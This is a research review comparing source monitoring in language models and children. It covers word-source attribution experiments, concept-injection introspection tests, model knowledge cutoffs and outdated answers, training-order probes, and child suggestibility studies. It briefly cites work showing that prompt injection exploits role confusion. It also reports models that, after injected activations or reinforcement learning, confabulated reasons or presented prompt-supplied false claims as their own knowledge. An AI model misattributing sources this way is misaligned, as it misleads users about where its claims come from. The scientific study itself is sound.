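| Knows about as much, leans towards "supplied" | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

The first model looks three times as good at recognising supplied words, although it can't tell them from its own at all. Its two scores add up to 100%, as they must for any model whose answers don't depend on the source.

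The real averages without feedback were 76.3% and 38.5%, so the models as a group were right 57% of the time. Llama 3.3 raised even that modest figure considerably. Ranjan and colleagues calculated *d′* separately for each run and found values near zero for most models, but Llama 3.3 averaged 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. Its 2.01 was a good score because, with so few words per run, the highest possible value for the shorter list was only about 2.8.

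For most of the models, then, the advantage for supplied words came mainly from a tendency to answer "external". The clearest example is one version of Gemma 3 27B, which got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback.

This undermines the explanation that supplied words leave richer memories. If they had left a more distinctive trace, the models should have been better at telling the two kinds of word apart, and *d′* would have risen. Bias alone can't show that one kind was better remembered. The models' bias does resemble a human one, since people given similar word pairs also tend to attribute imagined words to the experimenter. But people score well above chance on such tasks, so they can tell the two kinds apart despite their bias.

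The test may have encouraged the habit by showing the model only the first word of each pair, which the user had always supplied. If the model took the question to be about that word, it would answer "external" every time. The instructions said the question was about the second word, but they were long and written as structured data. Showing the second word instead would be an easy way to check this explanation. A preference for whichever option came first is a less likely cause, because the researchers varied the order of the options without affecting accuracy.

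The task also differs from recognising one's own writing. The model had to copy the supplied words, so "sweet" and "rough" both appeared in its own replies. The only difference was in the user's earlier message, which contained either the word or a blank. Any program that could search the conversation for "sandpaper" would have got the answer right. The models that failed either didn't find the earlier message or found it and didn't use it. Researchers could distinguish these two failures by asking the model to repeat the original pair before judging the word's source, much as Haigh and Robinson asked children to say who had felt the toy.

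### Could the software have cut off the early pairs?

A third possibility is that the earlier message was no longer in the model's context. Ranjan and colleagues ran the models with Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machines, and left the maximum context length at its default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the models would have been answering questions about pairs that were no longer in their context.

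According to PsychScanner's *Memory Types*, the experiment software would have kept all messages unless the researcher set a limit. But the code for Ollama 0.5.13 drops the oldest messages when a chat is too long, keeping only the system instructions and the most recent messages that fit.

Ollama's default context limit has changed. One of the files from the delayed test is dated 1 November 2025, when the limit was probably 4,096 tokens, the figure given in an Ollama help page. Ollama's *Context length* describes a newer default that ranges from about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the graphics card's memory.

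Judging from the published prompts, a conversation probably took 2,000 to 3,000 tokens without feedback and 4,000 to 8,000 with it. If these rough estimates are about right, the conversations without feedback fitted within the context limit, so a cut-off can't explain why most models failed to discriminate in them. Llama 3.3's good scores also suggest that its early pairs were still available.

The results with feedback are less certain, especially for the longer list, because losing the early pairs would produce the same results as poor source monitoring. Rerunning those conditions with a longer limit would show which explanation is right.

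### What feedback changed

Feedback removed the gap in average accuracy between the models' own words and supplied ones, but the models did not generally improve at the task, and their overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. They answered "external" less often, which raised their scores on their own words and lowered them on supplied words. The odds of miscopying a supplied word also rose almost fourfold.

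After 10 pairs with feedback, Gemma 3 12B's *d′* fell to −0.95, meaning that it was more likely to call a word its own if the word had been supplied than if it had made the word up. Ranjan and colleagues describe this as a systematic reversal of its answers. A model that is reliably wrong must be responding to something related to the right answer, so Gemma may have known the sources and mixed up the labels.

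The order of the questions offers a simpler explanation. PsychScanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback* lists a version with 10 pairs in which the right answer usually changes from one question to the next. The model sees the right answer to each question before the next one. If it repeated that answer, it would be right on only two of the remaining nine questions, and its *d′* would be clearly negative even if it couldn't tell the sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues say they randomised the order of the pairs, so this explanation depends on how often the published runs used such a sequence.

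The same guide reports that a newer model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, with a limit of 131,072 tokens, got all 10 questions right with feedback. This was a single demonstration run, and the model could have got most of them right by noticing how often the answers alternated. Still, the result suggests that near-chance performance is not a general limit of language models.

In the delayed test, the models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, once the analysis accounted for the model and the conditions. With feedback, Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart, but it then tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, because it was more confident about one kind of word than the other. Among supplied words alone, its confidence became a better guide to accuracy.

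People have a similar problem. In the human study that supplied the word pairs, participants were as certain when they misattributed an imagined word as when they got it right.

### Related words

The pairs came from 36 word lists that psychologists use to produce false memories. For example, people who study words related to "needle" may recall "needle" itself, even though it wasn't on the list (Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith, 2011). The more related words people study, the more often they make this mistake.

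In Ranjan and colleagues' first experiment, related words had the opposite effect on the models, which copied the second word slightly more accurately when it was closely related to the first. The odds of a copying error were about a quarter lower for a pair rated 50 points higher for relatedness. This is probably because a language model predicts the next word, and it would have predicted "sweet" after "sugar" anyway.

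This is a weak contrast with people, because the two tests measure different things. People falsely remembered a word that nobody had presented, while the models had to reproduce a word that was still in front of them. The models also gave their ratings after writing the second word, so a model that replaced the word might have rated a different pair. For a fairer comparison, researchers could give a model the whole list, wait, and ask whether "needle" had been on it.

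In the delayed test, too, the models judged the source slightly better when the words were more closely related. People find the source of a related word harder to judge, because the word comes to mind easily and leaves little trace of the effort that would mark it as their own. The models' results show no sign of this difficulty.

### Disowning a word

A different experiment tested whether models notice words in their own turn that they did not write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed several Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word as the model's answer and asked in the next message whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

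A model could arrive at that answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said, or by using what it had already computed when it first read the sentence, including any internal preparation for an answer. Lindsey changed this earlier computation to test whether it affected the answer.

For each word, Lindsey had a pattern of activations recorded when the model was about to talk about that concept. Adding this pattern to the activations for the sentence made it look as if the model had already represented the concept. If the inserted word was "bread", for example, Lindsey added the pattern for bread before the word appeared.

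Claude Opus 4.1 then disowned the word much less often. In many cases it said that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why the sentence had brought the word to mind. With "bread", it withdrew its reason, apparently because the reason was too strange. Like Moscovitch's patient HW, who explained his four children by saying that they were adopted, the model made a mistaken judgement first and then made up a story to fit it.

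Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and included several controls:

- Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the change was not a side effect of disturbing the model.
- Adding the right pattern after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, did not work either.
- Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, to make sure that the added pattern had not simply overwritten it.

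The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many other Claude models showed it more weakly. It depended on changing layers slightly past the middle of the model. In another of Lindsey's experiments, which asked the model to name an added concept, layers about two thirds of the way through worked best. Lindsey concludes that models inspect themselves through different mechanisms in different contexts rather than through a single faculty.

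These controls are strong evidence that the model's judgement depended on its earlier activations, but they don't show that it remembered an intention. The added pattern could have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" seemed sensible when it worked out the answer again. Lindsey allows for this and treats remembering the intention and working out the answer again as the ends of a spectrum.

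The cache holds no extra trace of having generated a word, so the model can judge only how well the word fits what came before. It should easily disown a random word, but it has little basis for disowning a word it might well have produced. It might even disown one of its own words if the sampling software picked an unlikely one. Lindsey's experiment used random words, so it did not test either case.

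This fits the source-monitoring framework better than the word-pair results do. Lindsey in effect supplied a false trace of the model's own thinking, and the model accepted someone else's word as its own. A person's memory, however, may record the effort of producing a word, while the model's evidence comes only from what came before the word.

### Have other researchers found the same?

Most of the follow-up work described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) concerns another of Lindsey's tests, in which the model is told that a researcher may add a concept to its activations and must say whether one has been added. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the added concepts, with almost no false alarms.

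Results from open models are mixed. One replication succeeded with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which a little extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5%. But *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with a much larger model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) may explain some of the failures. In that study, the written answers of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights normally denied that anything had been added, but the probabilities it assigned to possible answers reflected the change.

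A model may be able to detect an added concept without examining its own state. *Introspection or entropy?* tested whether adding a concept also pushes a model towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and argues that the open models were reacting to disturbed output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a study in which Lederman and Mahowald considered whether a model notices only that the text looks unusual beside the added concept.

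That last idea could also explain the disowned words. A random word looks wrong after an ordinary sentence, and adding the matching concept makes it look right. These follow-ups concern detection, so they don't show whether models other than Claude would disown inserted words and be fooled in the same way.

### Who said what in a conversation

Chat software labels each turn with its speaker, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's internal representation of who is speaking can follow the style of a text instead of its label.

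Group conversations are harder because the software's labels don't distinguish the participants. When a user pastes in a chat between eight friends, the whole chat is labeled as the user's turn. The model has to rely on names in the text, but people in group chats use nicknames, reply to messages far above and carry on several discussions at once. Working out who said what is external source monitoring, except that the model can reread the conversation.

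*CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, includes such conversations among its 405 tasks. In one, the model reads a long chat about a book club dinner and has to work out the final date and place, who could attend, and who took charge of arranging it. The researchers found that models often confused who the participants were and what they were referring to, and so misunderstood the chat and failed the task.

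The ten models solved an average of 13.8% of the benchmark's tasks, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. Newer models have since scored higher. These figures reflect much more than errors about who said what, because the benchmark also includes personal notes, fitness records and game logs, and a model can correctly identify each speaker but still draw the wrong conclusion from what they said.

Text length was not strongly related to success. The conversations and other social exchanges averaged about 12,900 tokens, well within what these models can process, so the models probably had the relevant messages available when they mixed up the speakers. Most of Ranjan and colleagues' models probably also had the relevant text available when they misjudged the source of a word without feedback.

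## Why do language models misdate what they know?

Language models learn most dates from text, as they learn other facts. They tend to get a date wrong if it was rare in that text, and to give an outdated answer if older text outweighed newer text. Training can also leave a trace of how recently a model learned about something, but this trace doesn't correspond to a calendar date.

A model can make at least four kinds of error about time:

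- **When an event happened:** A model correctly names the king of Sweden but gives the wrong date for the start of his reign.
- **When a fact was true:** A model that knows Vietnam merged many of its provinces in 2025 still places an address in a province that no longer exists.
- **When the model learned something:** A model says that it met a made-up name in the first stage of its training, when it met the name in the second.
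- **What year it is now:** A model repeats that the current year is 2058, as its instructions state, but still writes about 2030 in the future tense.

A model can learn when events happened and when facts were true without remembering anything about its own training. The "always knew it" experiments asked children when they had learned something, so they match only the question of when a model learned something.

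### Right answers with wrong dates

*Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates its questions from databases that store when each fact started and stopped being true. The researchers asked eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, about current facts, such as who leads a country, and told the models to state the dates they relied on. The table shows some of the results for facts from Wikipedia.

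| Model | Answer right | Answer and date both right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Average of all eight | 56.9% | 35.2% |

On average, nearly two in five right answers came with a wrong date. The language model that checked the dates was right only 91.1% of the time, so the true figure could be somewhat different. Gemma 2 gave slightly more right answers than Llama 3.1 but far fewer right dates, so accuracy on facts is partly separate from accuracy on dates.

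Text about a king mentions his name far more often than the day he took the throne, and a guess at a date can be wrong in many more ways, so these errors don't show that the models had lost track of anything. Kim and colleagues also found that models answering questions about countries from memory generally did better on later years, up to about 2010. They suggest that the training data covered some periods better than others.

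Some errors come from faulty reasoning about a date the model may well know. One model was asked which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. It answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001 itself, apparently because it matched the date to the president and ignored "half a year before".

### How recent is a model's knowledge?

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually state one, and many chatbots give one if asked, but the two dates often differ. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, compared both with what models could answer. They selected 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have reliably answered beforehand, such as when an actor died. They then ordered each model's scores by date and used an algorithm to find sudden drops.

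| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok 4 and gpt-oss-120b both gave a cutoff well before their knowledge fell off. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained gpt-oss-120b to be cautious, or that it can't assess its own training data. It may also be repeating a date from that data. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and a lot of text on the web must mention it. The model would then be giving a typical answer to the question instead of one about itself, like a model that credits a claim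 to a well-known author.

A measured drop in a model's scores may not mark the end of its training data. Google gives August 2024 as the cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the last drop came in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. The smaller model scored poorly throughout, so it may have learned less from the last months of text.

Claude Sonnet 4's first drop is also hard to interpret. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer trained it on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. But models from nine developers show a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, which suggests a shared cause, such as harder questions from that date on or a common source of training text.

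Refusals can also make a model's knowledge seem to end earlier than it does. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, a month later than the official one, it correctly answered 15 November. But in October the press had already discussed a November visit, so Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date.

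A single cutoff date can hide differences between kinds of text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles and measured how well older open models predicted each version. One of these models, RedPajama, best predicted versions from 2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

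Cheng and colleagues found two reasons why a model's measured cutoff can differ from its stated one. New collections of web pages still contain many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions accumulate in the training data. For *New York Times* articles, which the researchers treated as fixed once published, the measured cutoff matched the stated one in the models they tested. A model can therefore contain information about recent events while its information about things that change is years out of date.

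### Knowing about a change but giving the old answer

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. For example, Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses belonged to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation.

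At least 20 models passed. But when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised that share to as much as 100%, depending on the model, so the models had the new information but did not use it by default.

The strict scoring makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2% of its answers, but in 70% it named the old province and then mentioned the change. A user would probably find that more helpful than either name alone.

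A question that names an abolished district could reasonably be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore left out the districts and asked about wards, the smallest units, by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first 85% to 93% of the time, so the earlier wording was largely responsible for their outdated answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the reform.

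Adding a date to the question could also cause new errors. It lowered the accuracy of Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 by 18 to 21 percentage points on addresses in provinces that had kept their names, because the models moved some of these addresses into neighbouring provinces. The date apparently led them to expect a change where there was none.

The position of the date also mattered. Many chatbots receive today's date in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. Phan and Nguyen tested 12 models with the date there and step-by-step reasoning switched off, and 10 of them still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the addresses. Putting "as of" and the date in the question worked better for most models. With reasoning switched on, this wording eliminated these answers in seven of eight models. The researchers planned these tests after seeing their main results,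 and used only 80 addresses and one run per condition.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, found the same kind of error in four small open models. For 8,746 changes of office holder, such as one chief executive replacing another, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new names. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes where a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability on a dated question, it ranked the older name higher when the question had no date. Adding a date at the start of the question restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of these errors. That rate is high partly because the researchers selected cases in which a dated question favoured the newer name.

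These errors were much less common than in the Vietnamese test. The two tests used different measures, but the age of the changes may also matter. The office holders changed between 2010 and 2024, so many of the new names had years to appear in text. When developers trained the models that knew about Vietnam's reform, there were decades of text about the old provinces and at most about a year of text about the new ones. Hossain and colleagues also suspect that models give outdated answers because older facts appear more often in training data, but did not measure this directly.

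### How a year in the question selects the answer

"Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several correct endings. Adding "In 2010" makes the answer Real Madrid, and "In 2020" makes it Juventus. In the usual account of factual recall, a model builds up information about the subject and then extracts the requested fact. This account doesn't explain how the year determines which club the model extracts.

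Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied this in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found that a year at the start of the sentence affects the answer in two ways:

- **Through the subject:** In the early and middle layers, the activations at "Ronaldo" take in the year and come to favour the team he played for then. Attention heads that respond to the relation, "played for", later carry this information to the last word.
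- **Directly:** From the middle layers onwards, the last word, "for", draws on the year itself. Feed-forward sublayers in the upper layers turn this into a preference for the right team.

Niwa and colleagues tested the route through the subject by running the same sentence with two different years and copying the activations at the subject from one run into the other. This raised the score of the answer for the copied year, lowered the score of the answer for the original year, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years. Adding an average "year" pattern taken from other subjects produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the activations contained something specific to that person in that year, not just the year itself.

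To test the direct route, the researchers transferred only the information that the last word took from the year. This closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two runs' scores. When they prevented the feed-forward sublayers at the last word from responding, the transfer closed at most about 1% of the gap.

The two routes work largely in parallel. Niwa and colleagues measured how much each one favoured the right answer over a wrong one when the other was blocked. In three of the models, the sum of the two effects was within 5% of the effect with both routes open, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. Questions about political offices depended more on the route through the subject, and questions about sports teams more on the direct route.

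Neither route works when a question doesn't include a year, so something else must determine whether the model gives the old or the new fact. This may be how often each appeared in training. Even when the model gives the older fact, it can be close to giving the newer one. When Hossain and colleagues copied the activations at the last word of a dated question into the same question without a date, the model favored the newer name in 72% to 85% of cases at the most effective layer. Adding a pattern they had designed to produce the newer name did so in 29% to 62% of cases, and even a random pattern of the same strength did so in 18% to 31%.

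Niwa and colleagues' findings don't explain why a date in the system prompt worked poorly in the Vietnamese test. That date also comes before the subject, so in principle it could affect the answer through both routes. Perhaps the models treated "today is" as information about the present and "as of" as part of the question. Niwa and colleagues studied only years at the start of short English sentences, and only questions that the models answered correctly.

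### Which year does a model treat as the present?

A model can indicate the current year without naming it. After "In 1960 there", it will probably continue with "was", and after "In 2060 there", with "will". van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to define an implied current year. It is the first year *y* for which

P(was or were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are or will | "In *y* there")

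In 13 models not yet trained to answer questions, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. It also changed with the data. For OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the implied year was 2021 after the main stage of training and 2023 after a second stage on a different mix of text. Counting which verbs followed each year in the text gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The implied year therefore seems to reflect how people in the training data wrote about each year.

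The year a model states when asked develops differently from the year its other answers imply. Before OLMo 2 1B was trained to answer questions, it stated very different years depending on the wording. After that training, it consistently said 2023, the most common year in the training's examples. The stated and implied years then agreed, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model had a single idea of the present.

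The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 1B with the current year in its system prompt, then told it that it was a different year, using 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. The stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time, but the implied year matched only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

This was one small model, and others varied widely:

| Model | Stated year matched the target | Implied year matched the target |
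|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the implied year matched more often than the stated one, so the stated year isn't always easier to change. None of the models reliably changed both.

Changing the weights didn't solve the problem either. In one test, van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the question-answering examples by a fixed amount before training on them. The stated year moved to within a year of the target, but the implied year came close only when the target was near the original year. With a target of 2223, the implied year stayed at 2022. Editing the weights that link years to verb tenses moved the implied year to within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year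 moved it but not the implied year.

The implied year also has a clearer mechanism. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the activations at the year that controlled the tense of the following verb. They found no consistent mechanism for the stated year, because the words and layers that mattered changed with the question.

A chatbot that gives today's date correctly may therefore still treat an earlier year as the present. This could help explain why many models answered with old provinces even when the system prompt included today's date, but nobody has tested that connection. A model might use the wrong verb tense and still choose the right province, or the reverse.

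### Can a model tell when it learned something?

To find out whether a model keeps track of when it learned something, researchers need to know the order in which it learned. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, controlled that order by giving extra training to Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model:

1. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up one such as "sjdhf". The model had never seen these names, so its earlier training could not reveal when it learned them.
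2. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group at a time, going through each group's questions five times.
3. They then asked about every name in a way that had not appeared in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the model's activations.
4. They averaged the activations for each group. They also trained probes to tell two groups apart, and tested them on names the probes had not seen.

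The average activations for the six groups of names lined up in training order along one direction. This direction was similar in four runs with different names. Probes could tell whether a name came from the first or the last group with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate on neighbouring groups, especially early ones, so the model distinguished recent training stages better than earlier ones.

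The researchers then changed the training to find out what the signal represents.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Train again on one earlier group at the end | That group moves to the most recent position |
| Go through one group 15 times instead of 5 | That group moves further towards the recent end |
| Add 30 rounds with all six groups mixed together | The order remains, but the probe falls to about 63% |
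| Mix all the groups from the start | The probe falls to 50%, no better than guessing |

Repeating a group moved it to the recent end, so the signal doesn't record when a name first appeared in training. Recency alone doesn't explain the signal either, because more training had a similar effect to later training, and traces of the original order remained after the 30 mixed rounds, even though all the groups were then equally recent.

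A simple difference in confidence doesn't seem to explain the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared names from early and late training that were matched on several measures of the model's confidence, and the probes still worked at most positions in the text. They did find a link between the signal and whether the model knew a name, since the direction that separated seen names from unseen ones also put the six groups in order.

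A model can also learn to report this information. The researchers trained a separate model in two stages, then used some of the names to teach it to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" It answered correctly for 79.8% of the remaining names. The model could use the signal to answer the question only after training on that task, and the experiment did not show that models use it in ordinary conversation.

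The signal is also much more reliable for names than for individual facts. In another version, the model trained on every name in both stages but with different questions, such as a person's date of birth in one stage and occupation in the other. Probes correctly identified which stage had included a particular question only about 60% of the time, and extra training on mixed data removed even this weak signal. So a model might have information about when it last trained on a person, but not about when it learned a particular fact about them.

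### Would the signal survive ordinary training?

All of these results come from extra training on finished models, the largest of which had 8 billion weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same signal would develop in a model trained from scratch, and no one seems to have published a test over a full training run.

The direction was similar across runs with different made-up names, an indirect hint that it may already have existed in the original model. The researchers also suggest that the direction might reveal the order of a model's original training data, but they did not test this.

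*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new facts into the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model. Each time the model trained on a fact, the probability it assigned to text about that fact rose, then fell until the next exposure. A model could in principle use this probability as a clue to how recently it was trained on a fact, but a fact seen many times long ago could have the same probability as one seen once recently.

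A model could not reliably date what it knows even with a perfect record of its training order. Developers usually mix documents from many years, so a model may process an article from 2022 before one from 2012. It may also learn about an event from a page written decades later. The second stage of OLMo 2's training moved the implied year forward, but this shift depended on the text used in that stage, and another developer could finish training with older text.

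### Temporal distance and location in children and models

The training-order signal resembles the sense of temporal distance that children have before they can date events. The signal separates events better when they are far apart. Anything that strengthens a memory can also make it seem more recent, just as vividness can make a person's memory seem more recent.

If a model relied on this signal, however, it would tend to mistake something it had learned long ago but practised a lot for something new. The children who took new facts for old ones made the opposite mistake.

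For events in the world, models don't seem to develop in the order that children do. Their training text is full of calendar dates, so they can learn that Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 without any sense of how long ago that was. To work that out, they also need the correct current year, and the year they state can differ from the one their answers imply. These experiments don't show that models convert the order of their training into dates.

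Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reporting test can't show which kind of judgement is easier for a model, because with only two stages, naming the stage requires the same information as saying whether the model learned the name earlier or later. Researchers could instead train a model in six stages and ask which of two names it learned first, then ask which of two numbered stages one of those names came from. This would match the comparison that Tang and colleagues made with children.

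## What makes source errors worse or better in children and in models?

Adults can lead preschoolers to report events that never happened, and a false sentence in a prompt can lead a language model to state something it would otherwise reject. The errors look alike, but a remedy that works for children will probably help models only if the causes are also similar.

### Repeated suggestion

In an experiment by Ceci, Loftus and colleagues (1994), parents listed four things that had happened to their preschooler and confirmed that four others had not. The false events included a ride in a hot-air balloon and a fall from a bike that needed stitches. Once a week for 11 weeks, an interviewer told the child that their mother had described all eight events. The interviewer asked the child to picture each one, including what they were wearing and how they felt, and then asked whether the child remembered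 it.

Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke (2002), in *The nature of children's true and false narratives*, report that the children agreed to more false events as the weeks went by, and agreed more often to the balloon ride than to the fall. Even after adults told them that the false events had not happened, many still insisted that they had.

Ceci and colleagues attribute these errors to source misattribution and think the youngest children may be especially prone to it. The source-monitoring framework predicts such errors, because picturing an event repeatedly gives the memory the kind of detail that people associate with real experience. But the children also heard that their mother had vouched for the events, so the experiment can't separate the effect of imagining them from the effect of trusting her.

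Repeated interviews alone do not cause these errors. Bruck and colleagues describe 5-year-olds who answered questions about an injection they had received a year earlier. Children interviewed neutrally four times still gave accurate reports. Those who repeatedly heard false information included it in their reports, for example by saying that a female research assistant, not the male doctor, had given the injection.

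Expectations can also shape what children report. Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, studied 176 children aged three to six after a visit from a stranger called Sam Stone. Some heard beforehand what he was like, some later answered questions that assumed he had done things he had not, some experienced both, and the rest neither. Rosendaul, Su and Ceci (2023), in *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion*, explain that the description given beforehand was that Stone was clumsy, and that one later question was whether he had ripped a book on purpose or by accident, when he had not ripped one. Three- and four-year-olds reported many more false events that fitted his reputation than older children did.

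A familiar person can also make a suggestion without applying any pressure. Poole and Lindsay (2001), in *Children's eyewitness reports after exposure to misinformation from parents*, had children aged three to eight take part in science demonstrations with "Mr. Science". About three months later, their parents read them a story about the visit. It described two demonstrations the child had seen, two the child had not, and an invented unpleasant touch, such as a wet wipe that got close to the child's mouth and tasted "yucky".

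When an interviewer then asked what had happened, many children included events that were only in the story. One 4-year-old said that Mr. Science "washed my face and it tasted yucky". Older children did no better than younger ones on this open question, but the younger ones made more errors when the interviewer asked direct questions. According to Poole and Lindsay's *Supplementary Report* (2001), only about a fifth of the children mentioned the story while answering questions about the visit. An interviewer who did not know about the story would usually have had no warning that a child's answers might come from it.

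### Does the child believe it?

A child who reports a false event may just be trying to please the adult. Bruck and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers asked children misleading questions about a visitor to their class. The children wrongly agreed 14% of the time when they received no feedback, but more than 40% of the time when interviewers praised them for agreeing and criticised them for disagreeing.

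In *Lie for Me*, an adult openly asked children to accuse someone of something they had not seen, and many did. A second interviewer later told them that the first interviewer had made mistakes and asked them to say only what they had seen. Most of those who had made the accusation then told the truth, and most of those who repeated it did not claim to have seen the act. Only a few children seem to have mistaken what the adult asked them to say for their own memory.

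These children complied with a single request, whereas those in the 11-week experiment pictured the events repeatedly. The 11-week group's insistence after the correction is better evidence that some of them believed what they said, though a child could also stick to a story out of stubbornness or embarrassment.

### False claims in a prompt or in training

It takes much less suggestion to mislead a model than a child. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a single false sentence in the prompt was nearly always enough to mislead commercial models, although it did not erase what they had learned in training.

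A model's error is more like the children's if it repeats a false claim from the prompt as though it had known it all along. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested for this after reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. The test used 50 false claims from two public datasets, such as the claim that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet. Before this training, Qwen3-8B rejected all of the claims when the prompt did not present them as true. After it, models from three families accepted 74% to 100% of them without citing the prompt.

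The model resembles the children only in outcome. The children had built up a mental image over several weeks, while the model still had the false claim in its context. Training could also have taught the model to leave out the source without making it any worse at identifying the source.

When repetition during training leads a model to make source errors, the cause may be closer to that of the children's errors. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, copying facts into other documents strengthened the model's knowledge of the facts without strengthening their link to a source. Repeated imagining may have a similar effect in children.

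But that experiment didn't use claims that contradicted what the model had already learned. It also had no counterpart to the confusion between imagining and experiencing, because the model learned everything from text.

### Finding out that a source was wrong

People often find out that a source is unreliable only after they have learned something from it. They then need to remember which information came from that source in order to discard it.

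Roberts, Wood and Wylie (2021), in *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, tested this with two websites made for the experiment. One had a green background and the other an orange one, and each had a named author, Jeff or Linda. Both covered the same topics but gave different details. For example, one compared the energy used by leaving a television on overnight to that used by leaving the fridge door open for an hour, while the other compared it to running a microwave for an hour.

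A week later, the children took a multiple-choice test in which each question had one answer from each site and one from neither. Before the test, the researchers warned half of them that one site's author had made mistakes and told them to use only the other site. The table shows the share of answers from each site. For the unwarned children, "trusted" refers to the site treated as credible in the analysis.

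| Experiment and age | No warning: trusted / discredited | Warning: trusted / discredited |
|---|---|---|
| First, 7–9 years | 48% / 44% | 53% / 43% |
| First, 10–12 years | 50% / 50% | 58% / 40% |
| Second, 7–9 years | 48% / 36% | 53% / 32% |
| Second, 10–12 years | 46% / 45% | 57% / 36% |

Roberts and colleagues conclude that only the older children could use the warning, because only their scores for the trusted site were reliably above 50%. This comparison is a little unfair to the younger children, because they more often chose the answer from neither site. In the second experiment, 62% of the website details that the warned younger children chose came from the trusted site, compared with 61% for the warned older children.

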